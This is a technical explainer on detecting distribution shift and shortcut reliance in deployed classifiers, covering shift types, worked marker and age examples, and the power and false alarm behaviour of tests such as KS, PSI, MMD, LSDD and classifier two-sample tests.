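# Monitoring deployed classifiers for distribution shift and shortcut reliance: detection methods and false alarms

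## What can change once a classifier is in use?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or an email as "spam" or "not spam". Developers train it on examples whose correct class, the label, they already know, then test it on other labelled examples kept out of training. The test score estimates how well the classifier will do in use. This estimate is reliable only while new cases resemble the test cases, and they usually stop resembling them over time as hospitals buy new scanners, diseases become more or less common, or spammers change their wording. Monitoring means checking a classifier after release for signs that the estimate is no longer reliable.

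The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of an input X and its label Y. Distribution shift is any difference between P(X,Y) in the reference data, a sample from a period when the classifier worked well, and P(X,Y) in the data the classifier receives in use. The idea has gone by many names. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists six of them, along with published definitions of "covariate shift" that contradict one another.

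### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. There are more 80-year-old patients than before, but an 80-year-old with given readings is still as likely to be ill.

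Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the usual example of an outbreak, in which many more people have the disease but it still produces the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the correct label for a given input changes. Butler and colleagues describe how the clinical definition of sepsis moved from markers of inflammation to markers of organ dysfunction. After that change, the correct label for a patient's record could be different even though every reading in it was the same.

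In the outbreak, P(Y|X) also changes, because a given cough is now more likely to mean the disease. The outbreak still differs from a concept shift because sick people have the same symptoms as before. A table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists which quantities change under each type of shift, and P(Y|X) stays the same only under the types of covariate shift.

Distinguishing the kinds of shift matters because each kind implies an assumption about what has not changed, and a monitor without labels needs such an assumption. According to *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), detecting, measuring and correcting a shift from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about how P(X,Y) changes.

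Researchers disagree about how often a shift is purely of one kind. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set mixed shifts aside in 2012 as rarer than the pure kinds and too hard to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that in healthcare most shifts are mixed. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) makes a similar point about epidemics, in which the share of sick people rises while mutations and partly effective vaccines alter the symptoms. The later view is more plausible, at least for medicine, because moving a classifier to a new hospital can change the patients, the machines and the disease rates all at once. The three kinds are therefore more useful for describing parts of a change than for classifying whole changes.

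### Benign and harmful shifts

None of this settles whether a shift does any damage. For that one needs the model's risk, meaning its expected loss on a given distribution; the error rate is the simplest example. The owner of the model also has to choose a tolerance, the increase in risk that they are prepared to accept. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if

risk in use > risk on reference data + tolerance

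and benign otherwise. With an error rate of 5% on the reference data and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a shift that raises the error to 9% is benign and one that raises it to 11% is harmful. A shift that lowers the error is benign as well.

Large shifts can be benign because a model's error rate is an average over the cases it receives. If one group of cases replaces another on which the model errs equally often, the average doesn't change, however different the two groups look. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust a PFN* that any classifier's accuracy changes only when probability moves onto or off the cases it gets wrong. They also measured how 14 real shifts affected models for tabular data, setting the threshold between benign and harmful shifts at a loss of 4.8 points of accuracy. Seven shifts were benign and seven harmful. The effects ranged from a loss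 of 83.5 points for a model that predicts forest types to a gain of 9.4 points on the Adult Income census data. Accuracy rose on the census data because the shifted group was women, who had a lower rate of high incomes in that data, so "low income" was right more often.

How severe a change looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much it harms a classifier. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a handwritten-digit network on images altered by motion blur, by a zigzag drawn across the digit, or by moving the digit within the frame. Moving the digit, arguably the mildest change to a human viewer, was the only one that consistently pushed the error rate past a tolerance of 10 points.

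Measuring how far the data has moved is therefore a poor substitute for measuring risk. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the link between practitioners' drift metrics and performance loss as weak. Practitioners use these metrics anyway because labels for recent cases tend to arrive late or not at all.

### Cues, shortcuts and reliance

A cue is any property of the input that can influence a prediction. In a chest X-ray, a white patch on the lung and a letter printed in the corner are both cues. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere.

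The term "shortcut" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who use it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under other conditions. Their best-known example is a model that recognises cows on grass but fails on cows elsewhere. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance once position no longer went with shape. The ordinary test could not have revealed that the network relied on position, because classifying by shape and classifying by position give the same answer on every image in that test.

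Researchers have not agreed on one formal definition of shortcut learning, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) offer a workable definition in which the cue carries information about the target that the proper features lack during training, but carries none in deployment. Their models predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a problem. When they distorted the irrelevant features but left the right answers unchanged, the models' R² (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model trained without those features scored 0.45 in both cases, so the shortcut improved predictions before the distortion and worsened them afterwards.

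A classifier relies on a cue to the degree that changing the cue, with all else held fixed, changes its prediction, so measuring reliance requires an intervention. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped the laterality markers, the small labels that show left and right, between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved towards the class in which the transplanted marker was more common, and moved significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

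A model that nobody retrains will return the same output for the same image next year, so its response to a marker in that image cannot drift. However, how often the marker appears and how well it predicts the label can both change. The model's average reliance on the marker across all patients can also change if the mix of images does.

A classifier's reliance on a shortcut changes only when someone retrains, updates or replaces the model, but it can then change quickly. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), image models relied less on a texture cue if it had predicted the label poorly early in training, but further training on data rich in the shortcut quickly eliminated this benefit.

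*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how training data can affect a classifier's performance at a new hospital. The researchers trained models on sets of chest X-rays drawn equally from two hospital systems, varying only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. When the pneumonia rate was 5% in both systems, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 at a third hospital. When the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, its AUC was 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals but 0.641 at the third, as one would expect if the model had learned to recognise the hospital.

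A shortcut can keep working at a new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well at other hospitals, so a model could keep using either one. A good score at a second site therefore does not prove that the model relies on signs of disease.

### The marker example

In an invented example, one scanner in a hospital stamps a small marker on its images, and staff use that scanner mainly on the ward with the sickest patients. Of 1,000 patients, 500 have pneumonia. The marker appears on 80% of the images from patients with pneumonia and 20% of the images from patients without it. A classifier has learned to predict "pneumonia" when the marker is present and "no pneumonia" when it is absent. It is right about 400 of the patients with pneumonia and 400 of those without, so its accuracy is 80%.

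Then the hospital reorganises its wards, and the scanner now serves everyone alike. Half of each group carries the marker.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with the marker | 400 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Healthy patients with the marker | 100 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Chance of pneumonia, given the marker | 80% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Images with the marker | 50% | 50% |
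| Patients with pneumonia | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions of "pneumonia" | 50% | 50% |

The classifier is now no better than chance, and it misses 250 sick patients, up from 100. The marker rate, the disease rate and the rate of positive predictions are all unchanged. The classifier also relies on the marker as much as before, since adding or erasing it still flips the prediction every time. Only the relationship between the marker and the disease has changed.

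In this example, P(Y) is constant and P(X|Y) has changed. Butler and colleagues treat this as a fourth kind of shift, typical of new imaging equipment, while Moreno-Torres and colleagues count it as concept shift in problems where the label causes the input, as disease causes symptoms. The classification also depends on what X includes. If X is the marker alone, P(Y|X) has dropped from 80% to 50%. If X is the whole image and the lungs show the disease clearly, each image still has the label it would have had before, and the shift is in P(X), with images showing both a marker and diseased lungs down from 400 to 250. A monitor that tracks the marker rate and the disease rate separately will miss this shift, because only how often the two occur together has changed.

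Zech and colleagues found a real but less extreme case at Mount Sinai Hospital, where the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, one of which left distinctive text on the image. A network told the two departments apart in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, a far weaker link than 80 against 20. The link between hospital and pneumonia was stronger. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on pooled data from two hospital systems. The model trained on that pool reached an AUC of 0.931 on data from those two systems and 0.815 at a third. The third system had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and the researchers could not identify everything that contributed to it.

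### The parts of a monitor and its errors

Any monitor has five parts. It compares reference data with a batch, which is a group of recent cases tested together, such as one day's X-rays. A statistic summarizes the comparison as a number, such as the difference in the rate of positive predictions. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic reaches a threshold. The fifth part is the response, in which someone checks the scanner, labels a sample of recent images, or takes the model out of use.

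In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled cases as reference data and received new labelled cases in batches of 50. The monitor warned the owner when a cautious lower estimate of the error rate in use exceeded a cautious upper estimate of the reference error rate by more than a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

A false alarm, in the strict sense, is an alarm when nothing has changed. Batches vary by chance, and an ordinary one occasionally crosses the threshold. For a monitor that runs indefinitely, the average run length is the expected number of cases before a false alarm. Power is the probability of an alarm when the change the monitor is meant to find has occurred. A stricter threshold reduces both false alarms and power, so a figure for one means little without the other. Nguyen and colleagues set their detector to alarm on about 5% of unshifted batches. At that setting,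 the better of its two versions detected at least 99% of the batches from six harmful shifts and 71% from the seventh, a heart-disease dataset.

Detection delay is the number of cases, or the time, between the change and the alarm. Larger batches generally make a test more likely to detect a real change, but they take longer to fill and process (*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, 2026). A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day and tests them in batches of 1,000 may wait ten days for its first full batch after the wards move.

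An alarm on a benign shift, unlike one on unshifted data, correctly detects a change, but the owner has no reason to act on it. Podkopaev and Ramdas count both as false alarms, because their test checks only whether risk has risen beyond the tolerance. For a test that checks whether the data differs at all, only an alarm on unshifted data is an error, and a low published false alarm rate may cover only that kind. On the Adult Income shift, where accuracy went up, 12 of the 15 standard detectors that Nguyen and colleagues compared raised an alarm on nearly every batch, at thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms on unshifted data. A stricter threshold makes chance alarms rarer but does little to prevent alarms on a benign shift as conspicuous as that one, and a larger batch only makes those alarms more certain.

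## How do statistical tests detect a change in the data?

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays from the months when its classifier worked well, and 100 from yesterday. The two sets will differ somewhat even if both came from the same distribution. Deciding whether they differ by more than chance would explain is called the two-sample problem. A test computes a statistic that measures the difference, then converts it into a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the distribution has not changed. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5% will raise a false alarm on about 5% of batches drawn from an unchanged distribution.

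The tests below need no labels. They can show that the inputs or the classifier's outputs have changed, but not whether the change is harmful. They differ mainly in how they measure the change, and each measure makes some changes easy to detect and others nearly impossible.

### Testing one feature at a time

This example uses a single feature, the patient's age. The reference patients split evenly into four age groups, and a new batch of 50 patients is older.

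| Age | Reference | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 25% | 5 patients (10%) |
| 40–59 | 25% | 10 patients (20%) |
| 60–74 | 25% | 15 patients (30%) |
| 75 and over | 25% | 20 patients (40%) |

Pearson's chi-square test compares the observed count O in each group with the count E that the reference data would lead one to expect:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here E is 12.5 in every group and X² is 10. If ages have not changed, X² roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of groups. With four groups, X² exceeds 7.8 by chance in 5% of batches and exceeds 10 in about 2%, so this batch would trigger an alarm at the 5% level. This calculation assumes the reference sample is large enough that its sampling error is negligible. The test ignores the order of the groups, which suits categories such as hospital departments but loses useful information when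 the groups are age ranges. It also misses any change within a group.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the exact values. Let F(x) be the share of a sample at or below x. The statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares at any x:

KS = max |F_ref(x) − F_batch(x)|

Half of the reference patients are under 60, compared with 30% of the batch, so the gap is at least 0.20. For a large reference sample, the 5% threshold is about 1.36/√n, where n is the batch size. For a batch of 50 patients, the threshold is about 0.19, so the KS test would raise an alarm too.

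The KS test is good at detecting shifts in the bulk of a distribution but poor at detecting changes in its tails. If the share of patients over 95 rises from 1% to 4%, the group has quadrupled, but the gap between the cumulative distributions at that age is only 3 percentage points. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for such tests, recommends the Anderson-Darling test for the tails but warns that it may react to noise there that doesn't affect the model. The guide also covers the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks. It is robust to outliers but misses changes such as a sensor's readings spreading out around the same median.

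A larger problem is that all of these tests, when applied to each feature separately, miss changes in how features vary together, such as the one in the marker example. Each X-ray in that example can be treated as having two features, the marker and signs of disease in the lungs. Neither feature becomes more or less common when the wards move, so no single-feature test can detect the move, however large the batch.

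The move changed how often each combination of marker and disease occurs. Before it, 40% of images had both, 40% had neither, 10% had only the marker, and 10% had only the disease. Afterwards, each combination makes up 25%. A chi-square test on the four combinations would easily detect this change, giving X² = 56 for a batch of 100 patients with 25 in each cell. But the number of combinations grows very quickly as features are added. Fourteen features with ten groups each give 10¹⁴ combinations, and nearly all of them would be empty in any real batch.

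### The population stability index

Banks monitor credit-scoring models with the population stability index (PSI), which has since spread to other kinds of classifier. It divides a feature, or the model's score, into B bins. If p is a bin's share of the reference data and q its share of the batch, then

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Each term is zero when the shares match and positive otherwise. For the age example:

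| Age | p | q | q − p | ln(q/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| 40–59 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 60–74 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 75 and over | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.228** |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. Some monitoring systems use a single threshold of 0.2, which this batch would exceed.

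These thresholds take no account of how many cases are in the batch. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that practitioners were using them without reference to error rates, and set out to supply the missing statistics. The main result, published with Joshua Naranjo and restated by Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, is that when nothing has changed

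PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom

where n is the size of the batch and m the size of the reference sample. The reason is that for small differences PSI is nearly the same as X² divided by n. In the age example, X²/n is 0.20 and PSI is 0.228.

The same PSI is weaker evidence of a shift when the batch is smaller. With 50 patients, chance alone would produce a value of 0.228 or more in about 1% of batches. With 20 patients in the same proportions (2, 4, 6 and 8), it would do so in about 21%.

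With 10 bins, a large reference sample and a threshold of 0.2, the formula gives a per-feature false alarm rate of 35% at n = 50, 1.8% at n = 100 and almost zero at n = 200. For comparison, Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran PSI with those settings on 14 features of the Adult Income census data. All 30 daily batches were drawn from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. The third column below assumes that an alarm on any feature counts as an alarm for the day and that the features are independent.

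| Batch size | Predicted rate, one feature | Predicted alarm days in 30 | Alarm days Singh found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.0008% | 0.003 | 1.6 |

The prediction fits at n = 50 but is far too low at larger n. Correlation between features can't explain the gap, since the formula gives at most 7.5 alarm days at n = 100, however the features are correlated.

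Part of the explanation is that the formula is inaccurate for small batches. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million unchanged batches with 10 equal bins. PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of batches at n = 50, where the chi-square formula gives 18.7%, and in 0.86% at n = 100, where the formula gives 0.30%. Correcting for an error of that size would still leave the prediction well short of 29 days.

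The rest may come from sparse or unequal bins, though this is an inference that Singh didn't test. Most people in the Adult data have no capital gains or losses, and most were born in the United States, so those features can't be divided into ten equal bins, and some bins will be small. A bin with 3% of the reference data will be empty in about 5% of batches of 100, and since the logarithm of zero is undefined, software has to replace the zero. If it uses a share of 0.0001, that bin alone adds 0.17 to the PSI, most of the way to an alarm. The chance of an empty bin falls to 1% at n = 150 and 0.2% at n = 200, which would fit the decline in Singh's false alarms. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise using the chi-square formula only when every bin has at least 5 expected cases, no bin is empty, and each sample has at least 400 cases.

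One remedy is to let the threshold depend on the batch size, n. For 10 bins and a 5% false alarm rate, the formula gives a threshold of about 17/n, which is 0.34 for a batch of 50 and 0.017 for a batch of 1,000. Where the formula is unreliable, a monitor can simulate the threshold. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, note that this is easy because the bin counts follow a known distribution if the data haven't changed, so the simulation needs only the reference shares and the batch size.

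Karasan and Hekimoğlu measured how often a threshold of this kind detects a shift in the mean of a normal distribution by a quarter of its standard deviation. PSI detected the shift 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample and 96% of the time with 1,000 in each. With 200 cases in one sample and 1,000 in the other, it detected the shift only about half the time, so a large batch can't make up for a small reference sample.

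A fixed threshold has the opposite problem in large batches, where it can miss a real shift. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a moderate shift whose true PSI was 0.1. With 10 bins, the estimated PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of batches of 50 but only 0.03% of batches of 500, because a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of 0.1. They count this as a failure to detect a real change. Raising no alarm could be reasonable if the owner considers a PSI of 0.1 tolerable, but nobody derived the 0.25 threshold from such a tolerance.

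The paper's own statistic, the PRS, starts from a stated tolerance δ, the largest change allowed in any bin's share. It is X² divided by n, with thresholds that allow for both chance and a shift of up to δ. The design is sensible, but the recommended δ shrinks as the batch grows. In the paper's examples, it is about 4 percentage points for 50 borrowers in 5 bins and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20 bins. A bank that uses the recommended δ will still get alarms about trivial changes in its largest portfolios. It can avoid them by setting δ according to how much change its model can tolerate.

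### Testing all the features together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed, compares whole cases. It needs a kernel k(x, x′), a function that scores how similar two cases are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average k within the reference data + average k within the batch − 2 × average k between the two

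If both samples come from the same distribution, a reference case is on average as similar to a batch case as to another reference case, so the terms cancel. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) equivalently defines MMD as the largest difference between the two distributions' average values of f, where f can be any function in a family determined by the kernel.

In the marker example, MMD detects a change that single-feature tests miss. A simple kernel for this example is 1 if two patients match on both marker and disease, and 0 otherwise. Two random reference patients match with probability 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.34. The probability is 0.25 for two patients from after the move, and also for one patient from each period. MMD² is therefore 0.34 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.09, whereas it would be 0 if nothing had changed.

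The monitor runs a permutation test to check whether an MMD² value is larger than chance would produce. It pools the two samples, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD². It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original. This works because, if nothing has changed, it makes no difference which sample a case came from.

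With a Gaussian kernel and enough data, MMD can detect any difference between two distributions. With limited data, its ability to detect a difference depends heavily on the kernel width σ. A common rule, described in *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of cases. A feature with a large numerical range can then dominate the distances and hide changes in other features. Computation time also grows with the square of the sample size, because the test compares every pair.

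Least-squares density difference (LSDD) measures the squared gap between the two probability densities, ∫(p(x) − p′(x))² dx. The obvious way to estimate it is to estimate each density and subtract. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2012), in *Density-Difference Estimation*, argue against this because good density estimates are smooth, so subtracting one from the other tends to make the gap look too small. They estimate the difference f = p − p′ directly, with a function g that is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the data points. The best weights minimise

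∫(g − f)² dx = ∫g² dx − 2∫g f dx + a constant

The first term has an exact formula. In the second, ∫g f dx is the average of g over p minus its average over p′, and both averages can be estimated from the samples without knowing f. The weights are θ = (H + λI)⁻¹h, where H holds the overlaps between bumps, h holds each bump's average over the first sample minus its average over the second, and λ is a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. The estimated squared distance is 2hᵀθ − θᵀHθ. Cross-validation sets λ and the width of the bumps by scoring each setting on data held out from the fit. A permutation test can then give the p-value, as for MMD.

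Because LSDD squares differences in density, it gives little weight to rare cases. With the same calculation on groups of patients, a group that grows from 1% to 3% of patients and one that grows from 40% to 42% each add 0.0004 to the squared distance. The PSI also depends on the ratio of the shares, so it weights the rare group's change about 22 times as heavily as the common group's.

The classifier two-sample test, which practitioners often call adversarial validation, trains a second classifier to distinguish reference cases from batch cases. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

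1. Take equal numbers of cases from the two samples, and label the reference cases 0 and the batch cases 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the 0 or 1.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cases set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If nothing has changed, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, so the p-value is easy to calculate. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n held-out cases, the power at significance level α is approximately

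Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the marker example, the best rule is to guess "reference" when marker and disease agree and "batch" when they don't. It is right for 80% of reference cases and 50% of the others, or 65% overall, so ε is 0.15. With 100 held-out cases and α = 5%, the power is 92%.

That figure holds only if the second classifier learns the rule. A logistic regression on the two features would stay at 50% accuracy, because it adds up a separate effect for each feature and neither has changed on its own. A small neural network or a set of decision trees could learn the combination, but would need more training data, which leaves fewer cases for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units could separate conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in every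 trial, using 216 held-out cases, while full MMD succeeded in 91% of trials. The second classifier also shows which cases it separated most easily, which helps whoever has to investigate the alarm.

### Images, text and the model's own outputs

A small colour photograph has thousands of pixel values, and a single pixel gives little information about the image. Monitors of images and text therefore usually test a shorter description of each input. This description can be an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. MMD or a classifier test can then compare the embeddings. The description can also be the output of the monitored classifier.

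Testing outputs has a mathematical justification under label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* calls the method black box shift detection, because it needs only the model's predictions. Since each class still looks the same, the model makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before. So if it flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a share s of patients is sick, it flags

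0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

of all patients. The flagged share changes if and only if s does. The paper proves the general version for any number of classes on two further conditions. Every class met in use must have appeared in training, and the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model predicts each class for each true class, must be invertible. A model that flagged 30% of the sick and 30% of the healthy would fail the second condition, and its flagged share would reveal nothing.

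The marker example breaks the assumption of label shift, and black box shift detection misses the change because the rate of positive predictions stays the same. According to DataEval, tests on the model's confidence raise fewer alarms because they ignore changes irrelevant to the model, but they also miss shifted cases that the model gets wrong with full confidence. Testing only the average output is even weaker. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how two attributes of loan applicants can shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged.

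*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), is the best-known comparison of these options for images. They altered test images from two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated, moved or enlarged images, removed images of one class, or made adversarial changes, which are tiny changes computed to fool the model. They varied the strength of each alteration and the share of images affected, then tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images at a 5% significance level, averaging over five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of shifts detected. Tests run on each value separately included a correction for the number of tests.

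| What the test compared | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities | KS on each | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Embedding from an untrained network | MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Raw pixels | KS on each | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Model's predicted classes | Chi-square | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Reference or batch | Classifier test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

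The model's class probabilities worked best overall, even though the theory covers only label shift and most of the shifts were of other kinds. Reducing the probabilities to a single predicted class lost much of the information. The classifier test did poorly on small batches, as expected, since it uses half its data for training.

These averages depend on which shifts the researchers chose, and results for individual shifts vary widely. The KS tests on class probabilities detected medium rotations and movements 67% of the time with 100 images. They detected the removal of images from one class only 7% of the time with 200 images and 40% with 1,000, even though this is a label shift, the kind black box detection was designed for. They almost never detected weak noise. Shifts affecting only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect.

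Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any shorter description of the inputs can stay the same while the inputs change, because many inputs map to one output. They speculate that such cases are very rare unless someone constructs them on purpose. The marker example suggests otherwise for models that rely on a shortcut. In that example, the relationship between the shortcut and the disease changes, and the outputs of a model that ignores the disease cannot reflect that change.

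In two of their results, the alarms were correct but of little use. COIL-100 contains photographs of objects from all sides. When the reference data had half of the angles and the batch had the other half, the tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also raised an alarm on MNIST's official split into training and test images, which researchers had treated as random. The sixes in the training set do lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sixes alone), but the difference is harmless.

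### A later comparison on tabular data

Singh also measured how well five of these methods detect a real change, using the same census data. Singh gradually raised the ages in the data over the ten days after day 30, by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. The detection rate is the share of those ten days with an alarm. The alarm threshold for PSI was 0.2. The classifier test used logistic regression, with an alarm threshold of 0.6 AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The false alarm figures are for batches of 200.

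| Test | False alarm days in 30 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | Days to first alarm, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.2 | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% | 2.0 |
| PSI | 1.6 | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% | 2.6 |
| LSDD | 0.2 | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Classifier test | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |

Singh recommends KS as the default for tabular data, and it is clearly the best on these figures. Singh reports false alarms for KS, LSDD and MMD at the ordinary 5% level and at a stricter level that corrects for the number of features. The two sets of figures are identical at every batch size, even though the text says the correction greatly reduced false alarms. At the 5% level, a single test such as MMD should raise an alarm on about 1.5 of 30 unchanged days, but MMD averaged 0.18 across all batch sizes. Both sets may therefore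 come from the stricter level, in which case the detection rates for these three tests are lower than the ordinary threshold would have given.

MMD never detected a 20-year rise in age, and a strict threshold can hardly explain that. Singh blames the default kernel settings. The scale of the features may be a more specific cause. One column of the Adult data is a census weight with values in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh doesn't mention rescaling the features. Without rescaling, the distance between two people would depend almost entirely on that column, and 20 years of age would make no visible difference. LSDD also uses a Gaussian kernel and did much better, so this explanation works only if the software rescaled the data for LSDD but not for MMD.

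The experiment also favoured tests of single features, because only age changed and it moved steadily in one direction. For a change like the one in the marker example, KS, PSI and a classifier test built on logistic regression would raise alarms no more often than on unchanged data.

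## Why do drift monitors raise false alarms?

A single test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one unchanged batch in 20. A monitor that ran one such test a month would average one false alarm every 20 months, which few people would mind. Monitors in use raise false alarms much more often because they run many tests, often on data that violates the tests' assumptions, and because many of the changes they find are real but harmless.

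### Many features and many days

If a monitor runs k independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − α)^k

If a monitor tests 14 independent features each day at α = 5%, it has a 51% chance of raising at least one false alarm that day, so it raises one about every other day. With 50 features, the chance is 92%. If the features are correlated, their false alarms tend to fall on the same days, so there are fewer days with alarms but more alarms on each. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that datasets at Meta can have tens of thousands of features. Testing 10,000 features a day at 5% would produce an average of about 500 false alarms a day, whether or not the features are correlated.

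The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the k features at level α/k. The chance of any false alarm is then at most k × α/k = α, again regardless of how the features are correlated. However, the correction reduces the power to detect a real shift. The table below assumes that one feature's mean shifts by an amount that a single test at 5% would detect 80% of the time, and that the reference sample is large.

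| Features tested | Level per feature | Power | Batch size that restores 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1× |
| 14 | 0.36% | 46% | 1.8× |
| 50 | 0.1% | 31% | 2.2× |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 10% | 3.1× |

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues warn in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) that power falls rapidly as the number of features grows. This is true for a fixed batch size, but the last column shows that a larger batch can make up the loss. Tripling the batch is enough for 1,000 features, if the owner can accept the extra delay. Singh's counts are identical with and without the correction, so they can't support any claim about the correction. Singh's paper also gives 0.05/14 as 0.007 when it is 0.0036.

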